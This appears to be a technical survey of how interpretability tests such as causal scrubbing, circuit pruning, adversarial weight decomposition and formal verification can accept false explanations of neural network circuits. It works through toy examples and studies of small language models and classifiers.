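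*MIB*'s private test set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so it tests whether a circuit works on new prompts, but it uses the same replacement rule. The dataset includes seven other kinds of replacement for each indirect object prompt, such as new names in the same pattern or the two original names in reversed roles. The circuit leaderboard uses none of them, although they could be used to test whether a high-scoring circuit still works when the replacement preserves different information.

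## How an incorrect hypothesis can pass

If a hypothesis is true, the swaps it permits leave the network's average loss unchanged. The average can also stay the same for other reasons, so a false hypothesis can pass. Chan and colleagues warned in their draft of the causal scrubbing proposal that they had no guarantee against this. Shlegeris later suggested thinking of the test as a way to compute a demanding prediction from a hypothesis. Such a prediction can be true even when the hypothesis is false.

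*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) looks for incorrect hypotheses that pass, using small computational graphs that the researchers built by hand. They knew exactly what each graph computed, so they could tell whether each hypothesis was correct. Causal scrubbing works the same way on trained networks, so any failure could also occur there, although the study does not estimate how often.

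### A test the method gets right

In one experiment, the graph added four random digits from left to right, as ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. The researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each order of adding the digits. All 24 predict the same total, but their intermediate sums differ.

The correct order had a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping x₀ and x₁ also gave 0, because the first intermediate sum is the same either way. The other orders had higher errors, which increased with the number of incorrect steps.

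Under the reversed order, the first intermediate sum would be x₃ + x₂. For the input [4, 9, 6, 1] that is 7, so the test may replace the activation with the one from [2, 3, 5, 2], whose last two digits also add up to 7. But the activation holds x₀ + x₁, so it changes from 13 to 5, and the total falls from 20 to 12.

### Errors that offset each other

In the simplest case where an incorrect hypothesis passes, the inputs are the four pairs of bits, all equally common, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The graph returns the first bit, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and replaces the first with a random one.

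| Input | Label | Output | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing raises the error on two inputs and lowers it on two others by the same amount, so the average error is 0.5 before and after. The researchers measured 0.51 because of sampling noise. They count this as 100% of the loss recovered, but shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero.

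The study's other example avoids that problem because the graph does much better than chance. Each input has three random digits followed by either 1 or −1, and the label is the sum of all four numbers. The graph computes this sum but always adds 2, so its absolute error is 2. According to the hypothesis, the last number does not matter. When the test resamples that number, there are three possible results:

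- In half of the runs, the number stays the same and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter, 1 becomes −1. The total falls by 2, which corrects the graph's mistake, and the error is 0.
- In a quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4.

The average is still 2. Shuffled labels give 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

This exact balance depends on using absolute error. With squared error, the errors of 4 would outweigh the errors of 0, and the average would rise from 4 to 6. That rise would show that something was wrong, but the hypothesis would still recover 96% of the loss, because the average with shuffled labels would be about 55.5.

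This kind of offsetting is possible only because both graphs make mistakes. Scrubbing cannot reduce the loss on an example by more than its original loss, so improvements can hide at most as much average damage as the network's average loss. Redwood Research gives that loss as 0.0003 for the parenthesis checker, so its scores could have hidden almost no damage. More damage could have been hidden in the induction experiment, because the intact model's loss was three times the difference in loss between a score of 0% and one of 100%.

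### Leaving out what opposes the answer

An incorrect hypothesis can also pass because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Redwood Research describes a network that relies on a heuristic that is not always valid, and has other components that inhibit it. If the dataset contains only inputs where the heuristic is right, those components only hurt performance. Leaving them out makes the heuristic look more powerful than it is, which can offset the loss from leaving out a useful component.

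Suppose a heuristic adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, a helper adds 1, and an inhibitor subtracts 1. The helper and the inhibitor are inactive on the replacement inputs, which are like Wang and colleagues' prompts without a repeated name, so each contributes 0 when the experimenter resamples it.

| Components in the hypothesis | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, helper and inhibitor (the full network) | 3 | 0.049 |
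| Heuristic and helper | 4 | 0.018 |
| Heuristic and inhibitor | 2 | 0.127 |
| Heuristic alone | 3 | 0.049 |

The heuristic alone matches the full network exactly, although the hypothesis misses two of the three components. The score is also a poor guide to improving the hypothesis. If a researcher discovers the inhibitor and adds it, the loss more than doubles, and the researcher may conclude that the addition was a mistake.

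Redwood Research's real example is the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. Leaving them out is part of why the simpler version of that circuit matched the full network so well. The choice of measure can make this problem worse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that scoring a circuit by the raw probability of an answer can miss negative components.

### Noise that shrinks

Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons and their interference adds errors to the output. To test an explanation of such a network, Redwood Research rewrites the output as the part the hypothesis explains plus an error term, and takes the error term from a random input. The errors then affect different examples but keep their usual size, so the average loss stays about the same. Redwood Research considers this a legitimate pass because the network only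 tolerates the interference.

The test's result is misleading if someone splits the error into two correlated parts and the test draws them from separate inputs. Suppose a network's output is wrong by e₁ + e₂, where both errors are 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The squared error is always 4. If the test draws e₁ and e₂ from separate inputs, they cancel half the time, so the average squared error falls to 2.

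That improvement can hide an omission. Suppose the correct output also depends on a component u, which is 1 or −1 equally often and is unrelated to the errors. If a hypothesis treats u as unimportant, the test resamples it, which gives the wrong sign half the time. This adds 2 to the average squared error, bringing it back to the original loss of 4. The hypothesis therefore gets a perfect score even though the network depends on u.

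By default, causal scrubbing draws e₁ and e₂ separately only if they feed different important nodes. Redwood Research says one of its experiments on the parenthesis checker shows the same effect.

### Information that enters through the replacements

Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis to choose replacement inputs. If the hypothesis refers to something the network does not compute, the choice of inputs can give the network that information.

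Redwood Research illustrates this with a guessing game. The network receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, the result of a scrambling function that the network cannot compute. It may answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", and the points depend on the mode:

| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A random guess is worth 0.5 points on average in EASY mode and −5 in HARD mode. The network therefore guesses in EASY mode and outputs "I don't know" in HARD mode. The modes are equally common, so its average score is 0.25.

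The false hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. For each input, the test draws a replacement that has the same output according to this hypothesis. Half of these replacements are EASY inputs and half are HARD.

For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, an EASY replacement must be one for which the network outputs 1. That output earns 10 points in the original game. With a HARD replacement, the network outputs "I don't know" and earns 0 points, so the average in HARD mode is 5.

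When the network guesses 1 on an EASY input, an EASY replacement leads to the same guess, which is worth 0.5 on average. A HARD replacement leads to "I don't know", so the average in EASY mode falls to 0.25.

The overall average rises from 0.25 to (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the intact network's score. The network still cannot compute a hash, but the test computed it to find replacements with the right answer.

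On its own, such a large rise would be a warning, because a true hypothesis should leave the average unchanged. But the extra 2.375 points could make up for useful components that the hypothesis leaves out elsewhere, as the shrinking noise did for u.

An incorrect hypothesis can also pass when the algorithm searching for a circuit has access to the right answers. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' pruning method to small language models trained on simple stories. One task was to continue sentences such as "when rita went to the woods," with "she" or "he". Drori then replaced the correct pronouns with nonsensical answers, "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's.

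The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The circuit cannot explain how the model does the nonsense task, because the model was never doing it. The search had enough nodes to choose from that it could create the behaviour by selecting the right ones.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero rather than resampling them, so this is not a failure of causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues, who replaced removed nodes with their mean values, had already acknowledged that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". But any score can be misleading if a search has optimised for it, and this could apply to causal scrubbing too, because Redwood Research hoped to search for hypotheses automatically.

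### Features that always coincide

If features A and B always occur together in the dataset, the hypothesis that a component detects A allows the same swaps as the hypothesis that it detects B. The test can therefore pass the hypothesis that a component detects B when it actually detects A.

A hypothesis that names the wrong feature can still score well if that feature usually matches the one the network uses. Suppose A and B are yes-or-no features, each present in half of the inputs. The network always outputs the correct value of A, but the hypothesis is that it outputs B. If the features agree on 95% of inputs, two inputs with the same B have different values of A with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, so the scrubbed network is wrong 9.5% of the time. Shuffled labels would make it wrong 50% of the time.

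| Inputs on which A and B agree | Errors after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 99% | 2% | 96% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 81% |
| 90% | 18% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

In this example, the loss recovered equals the square of the correlation between the two features. With a correlation of 0.9, a hypothesis that names the wrong feature can score 81%, which many researchers would take as evidence that the explanation is mostly correct.

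Drori found this problem in a trained model. In a simplified indirect object task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. In every prompt used for pruning, one person was male and the other female. A circuit could therefore get the same answers by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender.

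Drori ran the pruning method from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs produced low-loss circuits. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it must have been using the first name. Resampling would not have revealed the mistake if the replacements also came from the mixed-gender prompts, because any two of those prompts that match on the second name's gender also match on the first's.

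### Claims that are too vague

A hypothesis about a block's inputs and output does not specify the algorithm the block uses. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one graph takes two digits, x₀ and x₁, from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁. The hypothesis is that it checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The two checks always agree on positive numbers, so the scrubbed loss is 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

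The hypothesis makes a correct claim about the block as a whole, so this pass is not strictly an error. The researchers worry that people will read more into it. When there is an obvious way to compute something, people can easily forget that the test has not shown that the network does it that way. For instance, a claim that part of a network sorts a list is compatible with any sorting algorithm.

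The two descriptions can give different outputs on new data. For x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −1, x₀ is greater than x₁, but 1/2 is not less than −1. Someone who relied on the simpler description would predict the wrong output.

### Looking at individual runs

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on individual examples instead of the average, and reports that Redwood Research had begun to do so. Participants in the discussion of the study proposed comparing the two networks' outputs directly, for example by KL divergence. Both methods measure the change on each input before averaging, so opposite changes can't offset each other.

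The next table applies both remedies to the examples above, counting a higher game score as a lower loss.

| Incorrect hypothesis | Change in average loss | Average size of the change per run | Runs in which the output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph returns the second bit | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The last number in the sum is unimportant | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| u is unimportant, with errors drawn separately | 0 | 3 | 75% |
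| The network knows the hash in HARD mode | −2.375 | 2.875 | 50% |
| The heuristic works alone | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The network detects B, which always coincides with A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The graph compares the digits, not their inverses | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Either remedy exposes the first four hypotheses but not the last three, because with those the scrubbed network does exactly what the original does. Looking at individual runs also cannot reveal effects that occur only on inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

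### Whether an explanation has to cover harmless noise

Redwood Research knew about output comparisons but chose average loss, partly because comparing full outputs requires explaining everything that affects them, including noise. Its example is an untrained network with random weights. The network does nothing interesting, but its outputs vary from input to input, and a hypothesis would have to explain all that variation to match them.

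Shlegeris defended this choice in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls*. A researcher may want to know why a model does well on validation data in order to predict whether it will do well on other data, and that question is about average performance. If interference adds random errors to the outputs, an explanation that does not reproduce those errors has a high KL divergence, even if it correctly describes the mechanism that makes the model succeed. Shlegeris made the same argument about a heuristic that fires on some inputs without affecting average performance.

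The noise example supports his point. A correct hypothesis keeps u and draws both errors from the same random input. The squared error stays at 4 in every run, as it should. But each run now has a different input's errors, so the mean squared difference between the original and scrubbed outputs is 8. The difference is also 8 for the false hypothesis that u is unimportant. The two hypotheses therefore can't be distinguished by comparing outputs, but they can be by comparing the loss on individual runs.

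Another participant in the discussion replied that noise which is harmless on one dataset may matter on another. A heuristic that contributes little on the data studied could be crucial elsewhere, and a leftover memorised pattern could harm performance on new inputs. Networks probably contain many mechanisms that handle exceptional cases and barely affect the loss on a narrow dataset. A researcher who ignored them could wrongly conclude that the network's solution will not generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases.

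Another objection in the reply is that calling unexplained changes "noise" protects bad hypotheses. Suppose a researcher claims that a network uses only the sign of some activation. If doubling the activation changes the outputs, the claim is false, even if the average loss stays the same.

The reply is persuasive when the goal is to predict performance on new data, which was Shlegeris's own example. Whether noise will remain harmless depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the average loss on the old data. His argument is stronger when the question is only about an average over one dataset, because comparing outputs then penalises explanations for omitting details that are irrelevant to the question.

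Experiments can partly answer how much of a network's computation is harmless noise. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) reports measurements from a one-layer transformer. The researchers rewrote the network as direct connections between more interpretable units, then estimated how much each connection changes the output distribution and, separately, whether it lowers or raises the loss.

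Some connections are clearly noise. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so it can only do harm, but its effect on the outputs is tiny. Removing the 70% of connections with the smallest effect on the outputs raised the loss by only 0.01, and the connections with the largest effect were overwhelmingly helpful. In this model, an output comparison would therefore probably penalise omitting useful connections more than omitting noise.

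Averages can also mislead, because the measurements show that a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers needed a great deal of data to determine a connection's average effect with confidence. Opposite effects on the loss are therefore normal in a trained network, not just in artificial examples. However, the results come from a very small model on its own training data, so they don't show which connections would matter on other data.

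### The right output from the wrong parts

The discussion of Redwood Research's appendix gives one example that favours comparing outputs and another that shows the limits of doing so. In the first, a network has learned to output sin(x), but a researcher measures its loss on data where every label is 0. If scrubbing turns the output into cos(x), the average squared error over a full cycle is still 0.5, so the loss is fully recovered even though the network now computes a different function.

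Someone pointed out in a reply that the researcher had chosen the wrong measure, and that to explain why the network outputs sin(x), one should measure how far its output is from sin(x). The commenter answered that when a network is too complicated to plot, nobody knows in advance that it computes sin(x). Comparing outputs with those of the original network avoids this problem.

But matching outputs is not enough either. Suppose a network computes

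f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x),

with a separate component for each term. A hypothesis that includes only the first component matches the network's output on every input, as long as the other two share a replacement input and cancel. It still misses two of the three components. Someone who used it to predict what would happen if the third component failed would expect no change, but the output would double. The helper and the inhibitor escape notice for the same reason.

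Terms that cancel like this also occur in trained networks. Transformer Circuits Thread describes a feature that responds to line breaks and receives information about token position by two routes. The largest individual connections to the feature come from positions, and each route's contribution varies with position. But the two contributions nearly cancel, so their total is roughly constant. A researcher who examined only one route would think that the feature depends on position.

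A circuit can even reach the right answer by a method the network does not use. In one of Drori's pronoun circuits, the relevant attention head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence, whereas in the full model it attends mainly to the name. The circuit still works because it keeps only nodes that respond strongly to names, so nothing else gets through. Drori discovered this by comparing the head's behaviour in the two versions, which a comparison of outputs does not examine. Some nodes also changed function. One responded to women's names in the circuit but to men's names in the full model.

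Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often an output comparison ranks the worse of two circuits higher. They compared circuits of equal size on four tasks, including the indirect object and greater-than tasks. Under resampling, they measured each circuit's KL divergence from the full model and how often it gave the same answer as the full model on unseen prompts. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit with the lower KL divergence agreed with the full model less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

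Some of these disagreements are harmless. KL divergence depends on the whole output distribution, while agreement depends only on the chosen answer, so a small shift near a tie can change one much more than the other. When Geng and colleagues made pairs by editing published circuits and used resampling, the circuit with the better KL score had lower agreement in 4.4% to 7.8% of cases on the same four tasks, by an average of only 1 to 4 percentage points. When they used zeros instead of resampled values, this happened in 53.4% of cases on the greater-than task, by an average of 25.5 points.

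Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the changed inputs that a circuit receives during the test. A circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacement activations, not because it reproduces the model's normal computation. The researchers selected 100 persistent errors and corrected the preference in 96 by restoring some of the full model's original signals. This supports their explanation for those cases but does not show how many errors in general have the same cause.

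A participant in the discussion about sin(x) recommended using several measures, because a circuit that does well on one and badly on all the others has probably been fitted to that one. Using several measures would expose the XOR hypothesis, but not the hypothesis that omits two sine terms.

### More specific claims and different data

Redwood Research attributes the false passes involving inhibition and shrinking noise to hypotheses that are not specific enough. Each hypothesis leaves out a relationship that, if included, would have made the scrubbed network perform worse. In the noise example, a more specific hypothesis would require e₁ and e₂ to come from the same input. The scrubbed loss would then rise from 4 to 6, showing that u matters.

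In the experiment with four digits, a hypothesis that treats the whole graph as one block that adds four numbers passes regardless of the order of addition. The test could reject 22 of the 24 orders only after the researchers made the hypothesis more specific, with separate claims about the intermediate sums. *Practical Pitfalls* therefore suggests that a good evaluation should include a measure of how specific an explanation is, but Redwood Research had no settled way to reward specificity.

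Making a hypothesis more detailed doesn't always expose its errors. A researcher could divide the comparison of 1/x₀ and 1/x₁ into separate nodes and claim that the first holds x₀ when it holds 1/x₀. Any two inputs with the same x₀ also have the same 1/x₀, so every permitted swap leaves the activation unchanged and the false claim passes. Including negative numbers exposes the mistake in the comparison, just as prompts with two people of the same gender exposed the mistake in Drori's circuits. But a researcher has to suspect a rival explanation before choosing data that would distinguish it from the hypothesis.

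Redwood Research considered using causal scrubbing to check explanations the way a proof checker verifies mathematics, but concluded that this does not work. It suspects that no efficient method can reject every false explanation, because the problem is probably NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast general solution. It instead proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and seeing whether the score changes.

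## Searching for the worst case and certifying a bound

Causal scrubbing draws its replacement inputs at random and averages the results, so it can miss the replacements that do the most damage. Researchers have tried to find those replacements by search and to rule them out by proof. The largest change a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case effect, because a better search might find a larger one. A proof can give an upper bound, but researchers have managed this only for very small networks.

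### Adding details to a hypothesis

According to Redwood Research, the idea of having an adversary add details to a hypothesis came largely from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

The scheme needs a way to combine the original hypothesis with the adversary's. The *join* of two hypotheses preserves everything in the network that either of them preserves. There are two ways to define it:

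- **By swaps:** The join permits an activation swap only if both hypotheses permit it.
- **By graphs:** The researcher first gives both interpretations the same shape, adding nodes that do nothing where necessary. Each node of the join then holds the values from both originals as a pair.

In the hash-guessing game, for example, the false hypothesis was that the network outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode, and scrubbing raised the average score from 0.25 to 2.625. Suppose an adversary adds the hypothesis that the output depends on the mode. The output node of the join now holds a pair such as (1, HARD), and a replacement must match both values. A HARD input can then be swapped only with another HARD input, for which the network outputs "I don't know". The average falls back to 0.25, and this large change shows that the first hypothesis is false.

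The adversary's hypothesis doesn't have to be true, because a join can only forbid swaps, and if all the original swaps were harmless, forbidding some of them changes nothing. Redwood Research says that checking for such additions solves all of its own examples of false passes, including those involving noise and inhibition.

It does not solve every example. A different kind of adversary leaves the hypothesis alone and picks the single most damaging swap that it permits, which can expose mistakes that no join can. Take the earlier graph whose total is always 2 too high, and the false hypothesis that its last number s, which is 1 or −1, doesn't matter. When the test replaces s with s′, the error is 2 + s′ − s. This is never negative, so the average absolute error is

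2 + E[s′] − E[s].

Causal scrubbing draws s′ from the same distribution as s whatever details an adversary adds, so the average error stays at exactly 2 under any join. An adversary who can choose the swap will set s′ to 1 every time. The error is then 2 when s is 1 and 4 when s is −1, so the average rises to 3.

Choosing the worst swap can make the test reject a good explanation, because an error that is harmless on average can be harmful when its worst value is picked every time. The result is also a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, because it depends on one extreme case.

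### Why the search has no natural end

Redwood Research regards explanations of networks as defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. A hypothesis can therefore survive many additions of information and still fail with the next. This is why Redwood suspects that no efficient checker can reject every false explanation.

Ignoring a relationship between activations can make the network look better, as in the earlier example of shrinking noise. A researcher therefore can't avoid the search by treating everything as unrelated unless the hypothesis claims otherwise. That would work if ignoring a relationship always made the network look worse, because any important omission would then lower the score.

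The main unsolved problem is that an adversary needs the same freedom to rewrite the network's graph as the original researcher, but the two rewritten graphs are sometimes incompatible. Suppose a network outputs a + b + c. One hypothesis might use a graph that computes a + b first, and the adversary's might use one that computes b + c first. Swapping the value of a + b has no counterpart in the second graph, so it is unclear what the join should permit. Redwood Research calls this "a pretty bad problem" because rewrites seem very important in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for a while without solving it.

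One proposal for rewarding specific explanations was to limit how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the scrubbed inputs, so that nobody could pass the test by declaring everything important. The explanations that pass might also be too complicated for people to understand. Redwood Research considered this less serious than it sounds, because it expected AI systems or ordinary programs to use many of the explanations.

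### Attacking pieces of the weights

An adversary is easier to build when all it has to choose is a set of numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a method of this kind called adversarial parameter decomposition, developed by a team led from the interpretability company Goodfire. It splits each weight matrix W of a network into many simple pieces:

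W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece UVᵀ outputs the direction U, scaled by how strongly its input points in the direction V. The remainder Δ always counts as unimportant.

For every token, a second network predicts the *causal importance* g of each piece, a number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 must stay as it is. If the importance is 0, an experimenter should be able to remove the piece, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. The test multiplies each piece by a *mask*

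m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. An important piece always has a mask of 1, while the mask of an unimportant piece can take any value from 0 to 1.

The output must stay approximately the same for every combination of values of r. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses two kinds of sample. In *random masks*, each r is drawn uniformly. *Adversarial masks* come from an attack that adjusts all the values of r in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the KL divergence from the original network. Training also pushes the importances towards 0, so that the explanation of each output uses as few pieces as possible.

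This requirement is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. In the earlier cancelling network, removing C and D together changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under a joint test. Here both count as important, because removing either one alone changes the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of a decomposition that wrongly passes the joint test. For each text in a dataset, it has a piece invented to produce the right output for that text and labeled important only for that text. One last piece makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition is a lookup table and has nothing to do with how the network works, but it passes perfectly if the test removes all the unimportant pieces together. It fails if the test can leave some of them in place, because a piece invented for one text will disturb the output on another.

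The method shrinks weights instead of substituting activations, so it needs no replacement inputs. It therefore tests whether the network can do without a piece, which is closer to what zero ablation tests than to what resampling tests. A piece that supplies the same constant on every input, like the offset in the first toy network, would count as important even though it carries no information.

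### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP weight matrices. About 10,000 pieces were in use after training, and an average of 205 were important at each token position.

The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 when every piece with importance 0 was removed. These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training and 2.94 after 12%.

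Attacks did far more damage, and the amount depended on how long the attacks ran. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model on 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

| Steps of attack | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the attacked model is much worse than that model. All the damage comes from pieces that the decomposition labels as partly or wholly unimportant.

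These figures show why a failed search is evidence but not a bound. A researcher who stopped after 20 steps might have taken 0.83 as the worst case, but 16 times as many steps found a divergence almost 50 times as large. The table gives no reason to think 40.22 is the maximum either. Random sampling at least puts an upper limit on the share of bad cases, as the percentile bounds do, but an unsuccessful attack does not. Its value as evidence depends on how good the attack is at finding known failures.

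An explanation can also become resistant to one attack without becoming robust. To save computation during training, Bushnaq and colleagues carry the adversarial masks over from one batch of text to the next and update them three times per batch. They point out that the decomposition might trap this attack where it can't make progress, so for evaluation they start a new attack on every batch and run it for more steps.

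### The layer that plain masking missed

The same attacks can help isolate the pieces behind a single prediction. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction under random and adversarial masks, and found a set of 158. When they searched with plain masking, which multiplies each piece by its importance and tries no other masks, they found a set of only 14. The 14-piece circuit predicts ">" correctly under plain masking but fails completely under attack.

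Plain masking can make a necessary layer look unnecessary, as it did with the second of the model's four attention layers. When the researchers removed this layer's output pieces from the full model at the position of "v", the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model needs them. Removing the same pieces from the 158-piece circuit lowered the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks but left it at about 1.000 under plain masking.

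A result from the last attention layer shows how removing a piece differs from resampling it. Removing all but one of that layer's output pieces barely lowered the probability, to 0.498. Removing the remaining piece too destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece mainly keeps later activations at their usual size, which would make it a real counterpart of the offset.

They found a similar gap for "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

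| Circuit for "her" | Pieces | Plain masking | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found with plain masking | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Found with random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is still meaningful. It gives the right answer when "lady" replaces "princess", and its pieces match the two most important routes in the larger circuit almost exactly. One route carries the information that the princess is female, and the other detects a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. The small circuit lacks everything that suppresses other answers, which would also explain why it is more confident than the full model. Similarly, leaving out the negative name movers strengthens the right answer in the indirect object circuit.

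Random masks did not expose the problem. A search using only random masks found 14 pieces for the same prediction, but an attack still pushed the probability below 0.0005.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that a large share of published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers usually find them by masking without an adversary. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model. The attacks in these case studies also ran for only four steps, so a longer attack might show that more pieces matter than the 150 in the circuit.

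### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think an explanation should need to survive every possible attack. On any input, the inactive mechanisms in a network add a little noise, which normally mostly cancels. An adversary can change the output by removing only the mechanisms whose noise is negative. A researcher who demanded complete robustness would have to call all these mechanisms important, and the explanation would be nearly as long as the network.

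Suppose 10,000 mechanisms are inactive on a text, and each adds 0.01 or −0.01 to the output, with equal numbers of both, so their total contribution is zero. Removing a random half typically changes the output by about 0.5, but removing all the negative ones changes it by 50.

To prevent such fine-tuning, Bushnaq and colleagues use the same values of r for every text in a batch in their evaluation attack. If the noise has unrelated signs on different texts, removals chosen for one text will not reliably affect another. In the example, an adversary who must use one set of removals to push the outputs for 128 texts in the same direction can shift them by only about 3.5 on average. With 10,000 texts, the shift falls to 0.4.

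The argument is sound, but it probably does not explain the results in the table of attacks. Those attacks used the same masks on all 128 texts and still destroyed the model's predictions. This suggests that the decomposition has systematic faults, although an adversary with thousands of masks to adjust could still exploit some noise in a batch of that size. Applying the masks found on one batch to new texts would help separate the two explanations, because any damage that persisted could not come from noise specific to the first batch. Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim that their decomposition is robust enough, and they suspect that much greater robustness is possible.

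Part of the fragility may come from how the method divides the weights. Two pieces of one mechanism may be removable only as a pair, but the attack can remove one without the other. The method groups pieces into larger components only after training, so the attack is somewhat stricter than it needs to be.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest setting the standard by considering which removals people will actually make. Someone who wants a model to forget biology would remove the pieces that are important only in texts about biology. This choice of pieces is very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would go wrong on that text and few others. They accept that the inactive mechanisms play a small part in the computation, so an explanation without them is only mostly faithful.

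This standard works when a person chooses the removals for reasons unrelated to the noise. It is less reassuring when an optimiser chooses them, such as a model that exploits flaws in an edited reward model, because the optimiser may find exactly the combinations that a person would almost never pick.

### Certified circuits

*Neural network verification* is a field that tries to prove facts about a network's output for every input in a continuous range. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies it to circuits and defines two properties that a verifier can certify:

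- **Input-robust:** With the excluded components fixed at constant values, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every clean input in a given region.
- **Patching-robust:** On a given clean input, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's when the excluded components take the activations they would have on any input in a given region.

Patching robustness is a worst-case version of resample ablation. It replaces a sample of replacement inputs with all the inputs in a region.

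Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so the researchers combine the full network and the circuit into one larger network. To certify input robustness, they feed the same input to both halves and ask the verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the circuit half receives the clean input and the full half receives the replacement input. Extra connections copy the activations of the excluded components from the full half into the circuit half. The verifier tries to prove that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's output on the clean input.

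The verifier computes bounds that enclose the possible outputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. This can take an extremely long time, because exact verification is NP-hard even for networks built from simple piecewise linear functions. The researchers allowed 45 seconds for most queries.

The search starts with the whole network and goes through the components one at a time, from later layers to earlier ones. It removes a component if the circuit still passes without it. In the ordinary version, the circuit passes if it stays within the tolerance on a sample of three images. In the certified version, the verifier must prove that the circuit stays within the tolerance for the whole region around those images.

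The next table compares the two versions for input robustness. The networks classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB), or estimate a control value for an aircraft taxiing on a runway (TaxiNet). The components are individual neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others.

| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size of certified circuits | Time per certified circuit |
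|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than half a second each. The certified circuits were all robust by construction, so the informative result is that the guarantee required only one to three more components on average.

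However, the regions are tiny. For MNIST, no pixel could change by more than 0.01. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits needed an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

The tolerance δ also matters. For the traffic signs it was 5, and a change of 5 in one logit can alter the odds of an answer by a factor of about 150. For the three classifiers, the main experiments bound only the logit of the correct class, so a certified circuit might still choose a different class from the full network. On MNIST, the researchers also tried requiring the top class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up. Under this condition, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits.

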